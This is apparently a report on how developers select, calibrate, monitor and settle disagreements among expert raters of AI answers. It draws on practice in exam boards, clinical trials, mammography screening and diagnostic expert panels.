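The threshold for referring an answer to a specialist should depend on the harm at stake. If missing an unsafe answer is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, an answer should pass only when the chance that it is unsafe is below 1 in 21, or about 5%. A rater who is 90% sure that an answer is safe puts that chance at 10%, which gives the developer a reason to consult a specialist.

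Confidence can also determine how much each vote counts. In the Dawid-Skene example, one rater who was 95% accurate outweighed two who were 65% accurate, which left an 85% chance that the answer was unsafe. A developer can do the same calculation with raters' stated confidence, but if the first rater's "95%" really means 80%, the chance is only 54%. Developers should correct each rater's stated confidence before using it as a weight. Otherwise the most overconfident rater gets the most influence, which Aiyer and colleagues say also tends to happen when teams talk face to face.

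### How pay distorts confidence

A rater who earns $10 for every completed judgment and nothing for "I cannot judge this" does best by guessing when they have no idea of the answer. The payment also gives them a reason to hide the guess if the developer then asks how confident they are. Fining raters for abstaining strengthens both incentives.

Paying raters to abstain when unsure can set the right incentive for each question but still reward them for skipping the work. If a right answer earns $10, a wrong one nothing and an abstention $8, the rater should answer only when more than 80% sure. But a careful judgment might take 20 minutes and an abstention one, so raters could earn far more per hour by declining everything. Hourly pay with a small bonus for a good Brier score on gold questions avoids most of this problem. The bonus encourages raters to report their doubts, but it can't make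 them notice errors they would otherwise miss. *Effects of deliberate reflection* cites a review by Fischhoff, who found that rewards, warnings and clear instructions did little to reduce overconfidence.

Fear of blame can make people underconfident. Kelly and Mandel cite earlier research in which intelligence analysts were most underconfident when they were likely to face the most pressure to account for their forecasts. Raters who could lose their jobs over one wrong answer to a gold question might also hedge or abstain on cases they could judge well. A developer that wants raters to report their doubts honestly should assess their confidence over many cases and never punish them merely for admitting uncertainty.

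## How are raters held to one standard once they are working?

Raters who pass an entry exam and know when they are unsure can still use the same scale differently, and how any of them uses it can change over time. A developer therefore has to teach raters a shared standard before live work begins and keep checking that they follow it. Examination boards, drug trials and breast screening programmes do both.

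### Teaching raters a shared scale

Standardisation usually starts with anchor examples, which are real answers that illustrate each point on the scale and whose scores experts have agreed on. New raters study the anchors, score some practice answers on their own, and discuss any differences from the experts' scores. They then take a test on new answers, and only those who pass begin live work.

The discussion can expose assumptions that nobody wrote down. Suppose an AI model tells a patient with chest pain to see a doctor "soon". One rater grades the possible harm as mild, assuming the patient will go that day. Another grades it as severe, assuming the patient will wait a week. Both know enough medicine, but they need a rule for reading vague advice.

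Problems like this were the most common kind described by 12 Google Health staff interviewed for *Iterative Quality Control Strategies for Expert Medical Image Labeling* (Freeman, Hammel and colleagues, 2021). The staff worked on projects in which clinicians labelled eye, skin, radiology and pathology images to train AI. On one pathology project, half the clinicians interpreted a question one way and half another, which made at least half of the data useless.

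Expertise sometimes made labelling worse. The best performer on a glaucoma project was an optometrist, and a colleague thought this was because glaucoma specialists tended to trust their instincts and disregard the guidelines. This is only an anecdote, but it is plausible because specialists normally use the patient's history and eye pressure to help diagnose glaucoma, and the labellers had only a photograph.

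The Google teams tested their guidelines before they tested most of their raters. On one project, a small group of clinicians labelled a pilot set, and the team measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha. The team then asked the clinicians about the cases they disagreed on, rewrote the guidelines and repeated the process until alpha reached a target. New clinicians took practice tests that explained their mistakes, and retook them until they scored 100%. These tests were mainly meant to teach, so unlimited retakes did not undermine them as they would an entry exam.

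Clearer criteria can raise agreement between raters. Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* reports improvements of up to 30% from changes such as telling raters to look for the required concept and two supporting details. But agreement may rise without any gain in accuracy. Raters who count supporting details will agree more often, but they may also give full marks to an answer whose details are irrelevant. Raters can likewise meet a target for alpha without scoring accurately.

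### Examination marking

Examination boards check raters' accuracy as well as their agreement. ETS, which runs the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, describes its system in *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021). Raters must pass a test before they score real responses, and those who fail commonly get a second attempt. Hidden gold questions then measure their accuracy while they work.

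The amount of checking depends on the raters and the exam. On one test with experienced raters, about every 20th response was a gold question, and each supervisor oversaw 12 raters. On another, where scoring took place only during occasional trials, every tenth response was a gold question, and each supervisor oversaw six raters. Supervisors also rescored a few of the responses each rater had scored. This requires no answer key, but it compares the rater with one supervisor instead of a consensus of experts.

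ETS advises retraining or removing a rater whose accuracy falls below a set threshold. The scoring staff may also need to check or replace that rater's earlier scores.

Boards differ over how often raters should retake the test. According to the *TOEIC Compendium*, an older ETS document, raters of an English exam had to pass a test every time they logged in, and anyone who failed twice could not score that day. This may be more testing than necessary. In *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE General Test*, Wendler, Glazer and Cline (2019) had 46 experienced raters score up to 630 essays each and found that the effect of one test lasted at least three scoring days. New raters might need to retest sooner.

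There is also good evidence that these tests identify accurate raters. Ricker-Pedley (2011), in *An Examination of the Link Between Rater Calibration Performance and Subsequent Scoring*, gave 45 raters a test of 75 essays and then another 100 essays to score, all of which experts had already scored correctly. Raters who did well on the test were more accurate afterwards, so it is a more useful guide than the credentials that failed to predict good journal reviews.

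Even a ten-essay test classified raters the same way as the full 75-essay test 87% of the time. That figure measures agreement between the two tests, not how well ten essays predict later accuracy. The study also tested whether the exam selects accurate raters, which is a different question from whether training makes them accurate.

### Psychiatric drug trials

Trials of psychiatric drugs depend on clinicians' ratings of patients' symptoms. The raters for one schizophrenia scale had to reach an intraclass correlation of 0.80 with expert scores, according to *A rasch model to test the cross-cultural validity*. The experts were four or five psychiatrists or psychologists with at least five years' experience with the scale, and they rated each recorded interview independently.

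Some trials check raters again after certification. In the protocol for *Multisite randomised controlled trial of trauma-focused cognitive behaviour therapy for psychosis*, a coordinator rates the same recorded interviews as each assessor until the two agree more than 80% of the time. The coordinator repeats this every four to six months.

In five trials described in *Audio-digital recordings for surveillance in clinical trials of major depressive disorder* (Targum and Catania, 2019), 397 clinicians certified as raters interviewed patients and scored their depression on a 60-point scale. Independent raters scored 3,736 of the interviews from recordings, without seeing the clinicians' scores. The intraclass correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.947, but 6.7% of the paired scores differed by more than six points.

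The monitoring team phoned clinicians whose scores were often far from the independent ones. The usual causes were interviews that were too short and raters who did not follow the scoring rules. After the calls, nearly all of these clinicians gave scores closer to the independent ones. Three did not improve enough and had to leave the trials.

It is hard to tell how much the phone calls helped, because the study had no comparison group of outliers who received no call. Some of the clinicians had probably had a run of unusual scores and would have moved closer to the independent raters anyway, an effect called regression to the mean. Targum and Catania also worked for a company whose business was monitoring trials.

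When the clinician gave a score of 40 or more, the independent score was 2.75 points lower on average, and when the clinician gave a score below 20, it was usually a little higher. This pattern puzzled Targum and Catania, who suggest that a live interview conveys something a recording does not. Regression to the mean may also explain it.

However, they had grouped the interviews by the clinician's score, which puts interviews that the clinician happened to score too high in the top group. At the baseline visit the average score was 31 and the intraclass correlation was 0.83. A patient who scored 43 would be expected to score about 41 with a second, equally strict rater (31 + 0.83 × 12). A developer that compares raters this way should group cases by the average of the two raters' scores, or it will see differences in standards that do not exist.

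Double rating also leaves some errors undetected. The independent raters heard the same interview, so if the clinician never asked about sleep, both could miss a sleep problem.

### Mammography

US federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, normally require doctors who interpret mammograms to read at least 240 under supervision in the six months before qualifying, then at least 960 every two years. *A machine learning model based on readers' characteristics to predict their performances* reports that European countries require at least 5,000 a year and Australia 2,000, and cites studies with conflicting findings on whether volume improves accuracy.

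*Optimum screening mammography reading volumes* (Cornford, Cheung and colleagues, 2021), one of the largest comparisons, analysed the records of 759 readers in England who had examined mammograms from 6.1 million women.

| Mammograms read per year | 2,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women recalled for more tests, per 1,000 | 58 | 53 | 45 |
| Cancers detected, per 1,000 | 7.6 | 7.6 | 7.7 |

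Busier readers raised fewer false alarms and found just as many cancers. But this doesn't prove that practice made them better, since good readers may take on more work. If people who rate AI answers are similar, a minimum workload might reduce false alarms without helping them catch more dangerous answers.

The UK also tests its readers directly. Everyone who reads mammograms for the breast screening programme must take part in PERFORMS, a scheme that sends out 60 difficult cases twice a year. About a third of the cases show cancer, so each test contains far more cancers than a normal week's work.

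PERFORMS scores correlate only weakly with everyday performance. Among 452 readers in England, the correlation was 0.18 for cancer detection and 0.15 for recall rates. The 56 readers with unusually poor test results found 7.2 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.9 for the others. Luck weakens these correlations because each reader sees few cancers in a year. Even so, a poor result is a better reason to review a reader's work than to dismiss the reader.

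There is less evidence that taking the tests improves accuracy. Chen, James and colleagues (2023), in *Symposium Mammographicum 2023*, describe an optional PERFORMS set that taught readers which harmless features to ignore. Among 317 readers who took the regular tests before and after this set, the recall rate fell from 37.1% to 34.5%, and the share of women correctly returned to normal screening rose from 83.3% to 88.0%. However, the two regular tests used different cases, and the published summary doesn't report whether readers missed more cancers.

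*Test‐set results can predict participants' development in breast‐screen cancer detection* followed 41 readers who took similar tests. Readers with higher sensitivity on the tests tended to improve their real detection rates more (a correlation of 0.69), but those with higher specificity tended to improve less (−0.53). Some readers may simply have become more willing to recall women.

Everyday results are a poor way to judge individual raters when what they must catch is rare. Burnside, Lin and colleagues (2014), in *Addressing the Challenge of Assessing Physician-Level Screening Performance*, calculated how many mammograms a typical American reader must examine to show with 95% confidence that they meet a minimum standard. The answer was 120 for recall rates and 2,770 for cancer detection. The larger number is more than the average American reader examines in a year, and it includes only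 about 12 detected cancers.

In three years of results for four doctors, two fell below the minimum for cancer detection in one of the years, although all four met it over the whole period. Judging the doctors on a single year would therefore have been misleading, and a developer that judged raters by how many dangerous answers they caught last month would make the same mistake. This is a strong reason to add known dangerous answers to raters' work.

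### Detecting drift

Drift is a change over time in how a rater applies the same standard. After rating hundreds of safe answers, a doctor may start to expect the next one to be safe. A lawyer who sees better drafts every month may become harsher without noticing.

Developers can check for drift by having raters rescore old cases. On one exam, ETS mixed 2,000 responses from the previous three years into each year's scoring without telling raters which ones were old. It grouped these responses by original score and investigated whenever a group's new average differed from that score by more than 0.25 points.

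Regression to the mean also distorts this comparison. On a five-point scale with an average of 3 and a reliability of 0.8, responses that first scored 5 should average about 4.6 the second time, even if nobody's standards have changed. Comparing the average first and second scores of a random sample of responses avoids the problem.

Double rating shows whether raters are drifting apart. On the same exam, ETS had two people score a random 5% of responses. It investigated when monthly agreement fell outside its range for the previous two years or moved in one direction for several months. Agreement stays the same if all the raters become more lenient together, so gold questions are needed to detect that.

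A control chart helps to separate a real fall in accuracy from bad luck. The developer plots a rater's score on each batch of gold questions and investigates if it drops below a lower limit:

lower limit = p − 3√(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the rater's usual accuracy and n is the number of gold questions in a batch. The square root is the standard deviation (sigma), so this is a three-sigma limit. For a rater who is usually 90% accurate and answers 50 gold questions per batch, the limit is 0.90 − 3 × 0.042, or about 77%, so a score of 38 or fewer correct answers triggers the alarm.

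If the rater's true accuracy falls to 82%, nearly doubling the errors, the three-sigma limit has only about an 18% chance of raising an alarm in any one batch. A two-sigma limit would increase that chance to 41%, but it would also give a false alarm for a steady rater about once in 41 batches, instead of once in about 310.

A cumulative chart does better because it remembers earlier batches:

new total = old total + errors in this batch − 7

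After each batch, the developer subtracts seven from the rater's number of errors and adds the result to a running total, resetting the total to zero if it would go negative. Seven is halfway between the five errors expected at 90% accuracy and the nine expected at 82%. The total therefore stays near zero for a rater who remains at 90%, but rises by about two points per batch for one who has slipped to 82%. In this example, the developer investigates when the total reaches 6.

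| Batch | Score | Errors | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 92% | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 82% | 9 | 2 |
| 4 | 84% | 8 | 3 |
| 5 | 80% | 10 | 6 |

No single score comes near the 77% limit, but the cumulative chart signals at the fifth batch. Starting from zero, the cumulative chart takes an average of about 3.5 batches to detect a fall to 82%, compared with 5.7 for the ordinary chart. Both produce a false alarm for a steady rater about once in 300 batches.

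That is still slow, because 3.5 batches is about 3,500 ratings if one response in 20 is a gold question. The developer can save some time by updating the total after every gold question, adding 0.86 for an error and subtracting 0.14 for a correct answer, but it would have to set a new alarm level.

Overall accuracy can hide missed dangers during live work, just as it can in an entry exam. One of Freeman and colleagues' teams used hidden gold cases and found a clinician who worked much faster than the others and marked almost every image as healthy. This clinician caught almost no disease, but had an overall accuracy not far below everyone else's because disease was rare. Developers therefore need a separate chart for the unsafe cases.

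The other three teams used only spot checks, mostly because good gold cases were expensive or hard to obtain. These teams may have had a similar clinician without knowing it.

An alarm should lead to an investigation rather than a dismissal, because 100 steady raters who each complete a batch a week will set off a false alarm about every three weeks. If several raters' scores drop at once, the cause is more likely to be harder cases, a confusing new guideline or an error in the answer key than the raters themselves.

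### Identity and conflicts of interest

All these checks depend on the rater being the person who passed the test. Recruiters have advertised $400 an hour to lawyers. An approved account is valuable at that rate, and its owner could sell it or pay someone less to do the work.

A developer can look up a doctor's or lawyer's licence in the regulator's register, but an applicant may be using someone else's licence number. The developer should also compare the applicant with an identity document on a live call, and repeat the comparison later without notice. A sudden change in a rater's accuracy, speed or writing style is a reason to check again, but it isn't proof of fraud, since illness or a new kind of case might also cause it.

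Even raters who are who they claim to be may have a reason to favour one result. *The use of videoconferencing with patients with psychosis* lists pressure to enrol patients among the suspected causes of failed psychiatric trials, and describes outside raters as a possible remedy. In the depression trials, patients needed a minimum score to take part. At the screening visit, clinicians scored them about a point higher on average than the independent raters did.

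Targum and Catania acknowledge that the gap might reflect inflated scores. But a trial that admits patients with high scores will also admit some whose scores were too high by chance, which could produce the same gap. The gap is therefore a reason for independent checks but not evidence that anyone cheated.

People who rate AI answers can have similar conflicts if they work for a competing developer, own shares in one or wrote the answer they are judging. Developers should ask raters about these conflicts and assign the affected cases to someone else. The company that supplies the raters also has a conflict, because it loses money when it reports that they are inaccurate, so developers should keep some gold questions the supplier has never seen.

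### Ratings written by AI

A rater who secretly asks an AI model for the verdict gives the developer an AI opinion at an expert's price.

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) found many cases of this kind in 2026. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes the conference's two rules for reviewers, one banning AI and the other allowing limited help. The organisers imposed the ban only on reviewers who had chosen it or said they would accept either rule. They also hid marks in the papers that would usually leave a trace in a review if the reviewer had an AI model write it from the file.

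The organisers found traces of AI use in 795 reviews (about 1% of the total) by 506 people who had agreed not to use AI. They deleted those reviews and rejected 497 papers belonging to 398 of the reviewers. They also removed 51 people from the reviewer pool for using AI in more than half of their reviews.

The true number was probably higher, since the organisers say the method was easy to avoid and may have caught only careless copying. They claimed that the reviewers had broken a rule they had accepted, but not that the 795 reviews were bad.

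ICML took unusual care to avoid false accusations. A person checked every suspicious review, and the organisers estimated the chance of falsely flagging even one review at 0.0001. Ordinary AI-text detectors are far riskier. Suppose AI wrote 100 of 10,000 ratings, and a detector catches 80% of these but flags 1% of the honest ones. It would correctly flag 80 ratings and falsely flag 99, so more than half of the accusations would be wrong.

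Hidden marks can also harm innocent authors. NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, used a similar check in 2026. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Sören Auer initially rejected a paper because he found the marks in it and thought its authors had put them there. He withdrew the accusation after finding marks in a second paper and seeing other researchers discuss them.

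Auer also objected that setting traps treats reviewers as suspects and damages trust. Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort, replied that researchers had overwhelmingly supported it because they were tired of copied AI reviews. Both points are reasonable, and a developer can partly address Auer's objection by telling raters in advance that there will be hidden checks, without describing them.

Asking raters to explain their judgments is another check. In *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026), 599 people judged whether AI agents had revealed private information and had to give their reasons. An AI model flagged vague explanations, and a person reviewed anyone with many flags before the researchers removed them. This is a sensible way to find careless raters, but it may miss those who use AI, since a model can easily write a specific and fluent explanation.

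An accused rater should see the evidence, have a chance to explain, and be able to appeal to someone who did not make the accusation. The developer can set the disputed ratings aside in the meantime. It could also ask the rater to judge a few similar cases on a live call, which would show whether the rater can do the work, though not who wrote the earlier ratings.

### Pay and time limits

Some bad ratings are a predictable result of developers paying per judgment. If a careful judgment takes 20 minutes and earns $20, a careful rater makes $60 an hour, while someone who spends five minutes on each makes $240. Freeman and colleagues concluded that the clinician who marked almost everything healthy was probably trying to finish as many cases as possible.

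Paying by the hour removes that incentive, but a strict time limit, like the one at Google's contractor, can have the same effect.

The depression trials suggest that rushing affects ratings of hard cases most. Among patients with very severe scores, the two ratings differed by more than six points in five of ten screening interviews that lasted 12 minutes or less, compared with nine of 52 longer interviews. For most other patients, interview length made no difference. The numbers are small, but they support basing time limits on difficult cases rather than the average one.

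Too much work may also reduce accuracy. *A survey by the European Society of Breast Imaging on radiologists’ preferences* cites Norwegian research in which readers' sensitivity declined once they examined more than 10,000 mammograms a year, perhaps because of fatigue and time pressure. Tamber and colleagues reduced the number of cases in each assignment to six after small trials of their task.

Developers can use speed to decide whose work to check, but a fast rater may be good at the task. Before accusing anyone of rushing, developers should compare raters on similar cases and look at their accuracy. If most raters are rushing, developers should change the pay or the time limit before replacing them.

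## What should be done when qualified experts disagree?

Even careful raters who share a standard will disagree on some cases, but the developer still needs a label for training or a verdict for a safety test. A majority vote is the obvious shortcut, and whether it makes sense depends on why the experts disagree.

### Four causes and their remedies

Suppose two doctors disagree about an AI answer that recommends the antibiotic nitrofurantoin for a urinary infection.

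| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A slip | One doctor misread 50 mg as 500 mg | Show both doctors the disputed passage and let them correct their ratings |
| Missing information | The drug is unsuitable for people with poor kidney function, and the case doesn't mention the patient's kidneys | Add the detail, or drop the case |
| An unclear criterion | The rubric asks for "adequate follow-up advice", and only one doctor thinks this requires a date | Rewrite the criterion and rescore earlier cases that used it |
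| A difference of judgment or values | The patient has frequent infections, and the doctors disagree about whether preventing them justifies months of antibiotics | Record both views and the reasons for them |

A majority vote works well when experts disagree because of a slip, since several people are unlikely to misread the same number. It does little for the other causes of disagreement. If the case leaves out the patient's kidney function, for example, the experts are guessing, and a three-to-two vote only shows which guess is more common.

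In HealthBench, there was much more disagreement when information was missing, and missing information is common in real cases. Wu and colleagues report that specialists vetting the consultations for the NOHARM benchmark added missing details or made minor changes to the recommendations in 61% of cases.

Criteria can be unclear about whose standard applies, as well as about what the words mean. OpenAI told InstructGPT's labelers to make sure answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne points out that a labeler could read this as a question about company policy, community standards or personal opinion. If labelers read it differently, the developer gets a mixture of answers to different questions, which may partly explain why agreement is often low.

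Some disagreements don't need to be settled. Wu and colleagues let their physicians mark two actions as equivalent alternatives, so a model could recommend either of two suitable antibiotics.

To find out why raters disagree, a developer can ask each one for a one-sentence reason before showing them the others' reasons, then let them revise their ratings privately. A rater who made a slip will usually admit it, and one who writes "I assumed normal kidneys" has identified a missing detail. If the raters accept the same facts and read the criterion the same way but still disagree, they probably differ in judgment.

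### How clinical trials settle disputed cases

Clinical trials have a formal procedure for disputes like these. A trial of a heart drug might count hospital admissions for heart failure, but doctors can disagree about whether heart failure caused a particular admission. Many trials therefore send the records to a clinical endpoint committee, a group of outside experts who decide which events count.

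Seltzer, Heise and colleagues (2017), in *Use of endpoint adjudication to improve the quality and validity*, describe good practice for these committees, which usually work as follows:

1. Before the trial starts, the organisers approve a charter. It defines each event, the evidence the committee needs, the qualifications of its members, and what happens when members disagree or records are missing.
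2. Trial staff collect the records for every suspected event and remove anything that would reveal the patient's treatment.
3. Two experts read the records independently.
4. If they disagree, a third expert or the whole committee reviews the case. A committee first tries to reach a consensus and then takes a majority vote.
5. The committee records the original votes and the reasons for them, as well as the final decision.

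ICH, which sets international standards for drug trials, advises that committee members should normally not know which treatment a patient received, even when the patient and local doctors do. Local doctors may be enthusiastic about a new treatment or reluctant to blame a complication on their own care.

A developer can copy most of this by writing a procedure for disputed ratings in place of the charter and hiding which model wrote the answer instead of which treatment was given. Seltzer and colleagues also recommend starting the reviews early, while it is still possible to request missing records or improve the forms. A developer that waits until the end of a project to review disputes may find that a vague criterion has affected thousands of ratings.

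### Do the committees change the results?

Cochrane's *Comparison of central adjudication of outcomes and onsite outcome assessment* (2016) covers 47 trials, with 275,078 patients, in which both local assessors and a committee judged the same events. Ndounga Diakou, Trinquart and colleagues calculated each treatment's effect twice, once from each set of judgments, and divided one result by the other. A ratio of 1 means the committee made no difference. The average ratio was 1.00 (95% confidence interval 0.97 to 1.04).

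This average could hide real effects in trials where local assessors knew who had received the new treatment. In two such trials, the committee judged events identified by someone other than the local assessors, and the ratio was 0.76, meaning that local assessors made the new treatment look better than the committee did. In ten others, the committee saw only events that the local assessors had reported, and the ratio was 1.11. Neither ratio is clearly different from 1, but the difference between them was statistically significant. The ratios plausibly differ because a committee can reject false reports but can't add events that local assessors never reported.

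In *Should we adjudicate outcomes in stroke trials?* (2022), Godolphin, Bath and Montgomery reviewed 12 studies, half of them their own, and found no trial whose result would have changed without an adjudication committee. Adjudication cost about £2,300 for each decision it changed.

Even frequent disagreement may have little effect on a trial's conclusion. In *Impact of central adjudication of the score on the modified Rankin Scale*, local and central assessors disagreed on the disability scores of 25.8% of stroke patients. The researchers still concluded, with either set of scores, that none of the three drugs they tested had a clear effect. But the result for metoclopramide was close. Its confidence interval ended at exactly 1.00, the value for no effect, with the local scores and at 1.14 with the central ones.

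Committees matter most when a result is close. In the CHARM-Preserved trial, the heart drug candesartan seemed beneficial based on the local investigators' judgments but not the committee's. Seltzer and colleagues think the committee was right, because a later trial of a similar drug found no benefit.

The PARAGON-HF trial suggests that a committee can also be too strict. Wandel, Desai and colleagues (2024) report in *Centrally adjudicated vs. investigator-reported outcomes in randomized heart failure trials* that the trial's result was borderline when based on the committee's decisions, but positive when based on either the investigators' reports or a second expert review with looser criteria that allowed for uncertainty. Nearly 92% of the committee's rejections were due to inadequate documents, so it had often concluded that an event didn't happen because evidence was missing.

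Wandel and colleagues compared the two kinds of judgment in seven trials with 46,691 patients. The committees confirmed between 62% and 88% of reported heart failure admissions, depending on the trial. In the largest heart failure trial, 36.7% of patients died after a confirmed admission and 36.4% after a rejected one. Among patients with no such admission, 14.2% died. Many of the rejected events may therefore have been real, although any hospital stay can be a bad sign for someone with a weak heart.

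Both sides of this debate have a commercial interest. Seltzer worked for a company that runs adjudication committees. Novartis, which has to pay for such committees, sponsored all seven of Wandel and colleagues' trials and employed several of the researchers. The Cochrane review is a better guide than either side, and its findings suggest that committees add little when local assessors don't know which treatment patients received.

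### What this means for rating AI

A trial compares two groups of patients, so mistakes that affect both groups equally tend not to change which group does better. The same is true when raters compare two models without knowing which is which.

Suppose one model gives dangerous advice in 5% of cases and another in 10%, and raters catch 80% of the dangerous answers but wrongly flag 5% of the safe ones. The raters will report rates of 8.75% and 12.5%, which puts the models in the right order. But a developer whose limit for release is 6% will wrongly reject the safer model. A developer therefore has more reason to pay for adjudication when it needs an accurate rate, or a correct answer to a gold question, than when it only wants to know which model is better.

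Bias does more damage than random error, both in clinical trials and in training a reward model. In simulations of stroke trials, Godolphin and colleagues found that misjudging about 2% to 6% of patients in favour of one treatment could change the result. In one simulated trial of 5,000 patients, assessors making random errors would have had to misclassify 65% of the events to change it. Raters may start to favour a model whose style they recognise, so removing its name from the answers is only a partial safeguard.

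Committees are also more useful for some questions than others. In one trial that Godolphin and colleagues reviewed, local and central assessors agreed 88% of the time on the broad cause of a death. In another, they agreed only 54% of the time on how likely it was that the treatment had caused a serious medical problem. The second question had five possible answers instead of three, which makes agreement harder, but it also required much more judgment.

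### Panels that establish the correct answer

In *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research*, Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2013) explain that most conditions have no single error-free test. Diagnostic researchers therefore often ask a panel of experts to make the final diagnosis, which becomes the reference standard for measuring a new test's accuracy. Bertens and colleagues reviewed how researchers run these panels and recommended what they should report. *The LEADING guideline* has since proposed fuller reporting standards.

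The panel should not see the results of the test that its judgments will be used to evaluate. In *Eustachian tube dysfunction*, a study of tests for a common ear problem, researchers gave six experts each patient's history and examination findings but withheld the results of nearly all the tests under study. If the experts had relied on those results, the tests would have looked more accurate than they were.

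The researchers also divided the experts into two panels of three and had both diagnose the same 20 patients. This measures whether another panel would reach the same diagnosis, which agreement within one panel cannot show. But 20 cases give only a rough estimate. If the panels agreed on 16, the true agreement rate could be from about 56% to 94%.

*Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* compared an algorithm with the people who grade eye photographs for a national screening programme, but it let the algorithm help set the standard for judging both. For images that specialists did not adjudicate, the researchers accepted any grade on which the algorithm and the human grader agreed. If both missed the same sign of disease, the study counted both as correct. An AI developer would make the same mistake by letting an automated judge help choose the reference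 answers used to test it.

Agreement among people can be misleading too. In *Variability of Grading DR Screening Images among Non-Trained Retina Specialists*, three specialists graded photographs of 670 eyes for damage from diabetes. All three agreed on 385 eyes, and two agreed against the third on 257. The other 28 eyes received three different grades and went to adjudication.

The specialists mostly agreed about healthy eyes, but they all gave the same grade to only two of the 36 patients whose final grade was worse than mild. A developer that kept only unanimously rated cases would exclude most of the serious cases its test was meant to detect.

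### Discussion or deference?

When two raters disagree, they can discuss the case or let someone senior decide. In *Aspirin to target arterial events in chronic kidney disease (ATTACK)*, a trial protocol, two reviewers discuss each case and go to the committee's chair only if they can't agree. In *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, a study in Liberia, two optometrists graded each patient's eye photographs separately, and a senior eye doctor settled any disagreement.

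Discussion helps experts catch slips and facts that one of them overlooked, but they may also give in to the most confident speaker. Asking a senior expert to decide is quicker and more consistent, but it makes that person's habits the standard for every difficult case. The peer-review studies also found little sign that senior people judge better, so a developer should use accuracy on gold questions to choose who settles disputes.

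Even an excellent adjudicator who sees only disagreements will miss the errors that both raters make. Suppose two raters are each right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 18% of cases and both be wrong on 1%. An adjudicator who is right 95% of the time will get 5% of the disagreements wrong, which is 0.9% of all cases, so the total error rate is 1.9%. More than half of the remaining errors are in cases that the adjudicator never sees. If the raters share a misconception, that share will be higher. The developer should therefore also send the adjudicator a random sample of cases on which the raters agreed, without saying which ones they are.

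Using an ordinary third rater only for the disputed cases would give a total error rate of 2.8%. This is the same as taking the majority of three ratings on every case, because a third vote can't overturn two matching ones. If 22% of cases are split, as in HealthBench, using a third rater only for those cases would add 11% to the cost of two ratings per case, compared with 50% for a third rating on every case.

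The number of raters can also depend on how doubtful a case is. In the protocol for *The effect of SENATOR*, a trial that counted harmful reactions to medicines, one outside reviewer checks an event if the local investigator thinks a drug reaction is certain or unlikely. Less certain events go to two reviewers, and if they still disagree, more can be added, up to five. Kahan, Feagan and Jairath (2017) point out in *A comparison of approaches for adjudicating outcomes in clinical trials* that there is little consensus about which arrangement is best.

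A developer can get much of the benefit of discussion with less of the social pressure by having raters commit to a rating beforehand and give their final rating privately afterwards. If the final ratings usually move towards the same person's initial rating, the developer should check whether that person is more accurate or merely more persuasive.

### The RAND/UCLA method and NOHARM

The RAND/UCLA method works in a similar way. Researchers developed it in the 1980s to decide when a medical procedure is appropriate. The members of a panel, often nine people, each privately score the procedure from 1 to 9 according to whether its expected benefits outweigh its expected harms. The panel then meets to discuss the scores, and everyone scores again, without having to agree.

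Wu and colleagues adapted the scale for NOHARM. Each score represents both whether a model should recommend an action and how much harm a mistake could do. Three of the 29 physicians, at least two of them specialists, scored each possible action without seeing one another's scores, producing 12,747 ratings. The researchers don't describe a meeting or a second round of scoring.

| Score | Should a model recommend the action? | Harm if the model gets it wrong | Weight |
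|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Yes | Severe | 24 |
| 8 | Yes | Moderate | 8 |
| 7 | Yes | Mild | 1 |
| 4 to 6 | Uncertain | None assigned | ⅓ |
| 3 | No | Mild | 1 |
| 2 | No | Moderate | 8 |
| 1 | No | Severe | 24 |

The physicians' concordance was 95.5%, but scores could differ by two points and still count as concordant. Scores of 7, 8 and 9 count, even though one physician thinks that leaving out the action would cause mild harm and another thinks it would cause severe harm. The benchmark gives the severe error 24 times the weight of the mild one. Scores of 6, 7 and 8 also count, although one of the three physicians is unsure whether the action is appropriate.

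Physicians who agreed only that an action was appropriate, and then chose 7, 8 or 9 at random, would always be concordant. The figure is therefore good evidence that the physicians agreed about what to do, but almost no evidence that they agreed on the severity of the harm.

In 84% of cases, the scores were identical or two matched and the third was one point away, which is a stricter and more informative measure of agreement. Choosing at random between 7, 8 and 9 would achieve this only 56% of the time, so the physicians did agree to some extent about severity. However, specialists had to independently approve each consultation and its recommendations before it entered the benchmark. This probably removed some of the most contested cases, so physicians might agree less often about ordinary ones.

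To prevent a single alarmed physician from inflating the results, Wu and colleagues called a harm severe only if all three physicians did, and otherwise lowered it by one level. This caution suits a study meant to show that AI models can be dangerous, because it makes the researchers harder to accuse of exaggerating. But it is the wrong approach for deciding whether a model is safe to release, because it can understate harm. If each physician independently recognises a severe harm 80% of the time, all three will do so only 51% of the time, so the unanimity rule would record almost half of the severe harms as moderate or less. At least two of the three would recognise a severe harm 90% of the time.

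### Keeping the disagreement

A developer doesn't always have to reduce several experts' opinions to one label. Suppose ten dermatologists look at a photograph of a mole, and seven call it harmless while three suspect melanoma. A majority vote labels it "harmless", the same label it gives a mole that all ten consider harmless. A model trained on these labels has no way to learn that the disputed mole is more worrying.

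The loss also affects how the developer scores the model. Suppose one model gives the mole no chance of being melanoma and another gives it a 30% chance. Against the majority label, the first model gets a perfect Brier score of 0 and the second gets 0.09. Averaged over the ten opinions, the first model's score is 0.30 and the second's is 0.21, so the more cautious model does better.

Preference training has the same problem. If 70% of lawyers prefer one draft, the Bradley-Terry model puts the gap between the two scores at 0.85. If the developer records only the majority's choice, training will keep pushing the scores apart as though every lawyer had agreed.

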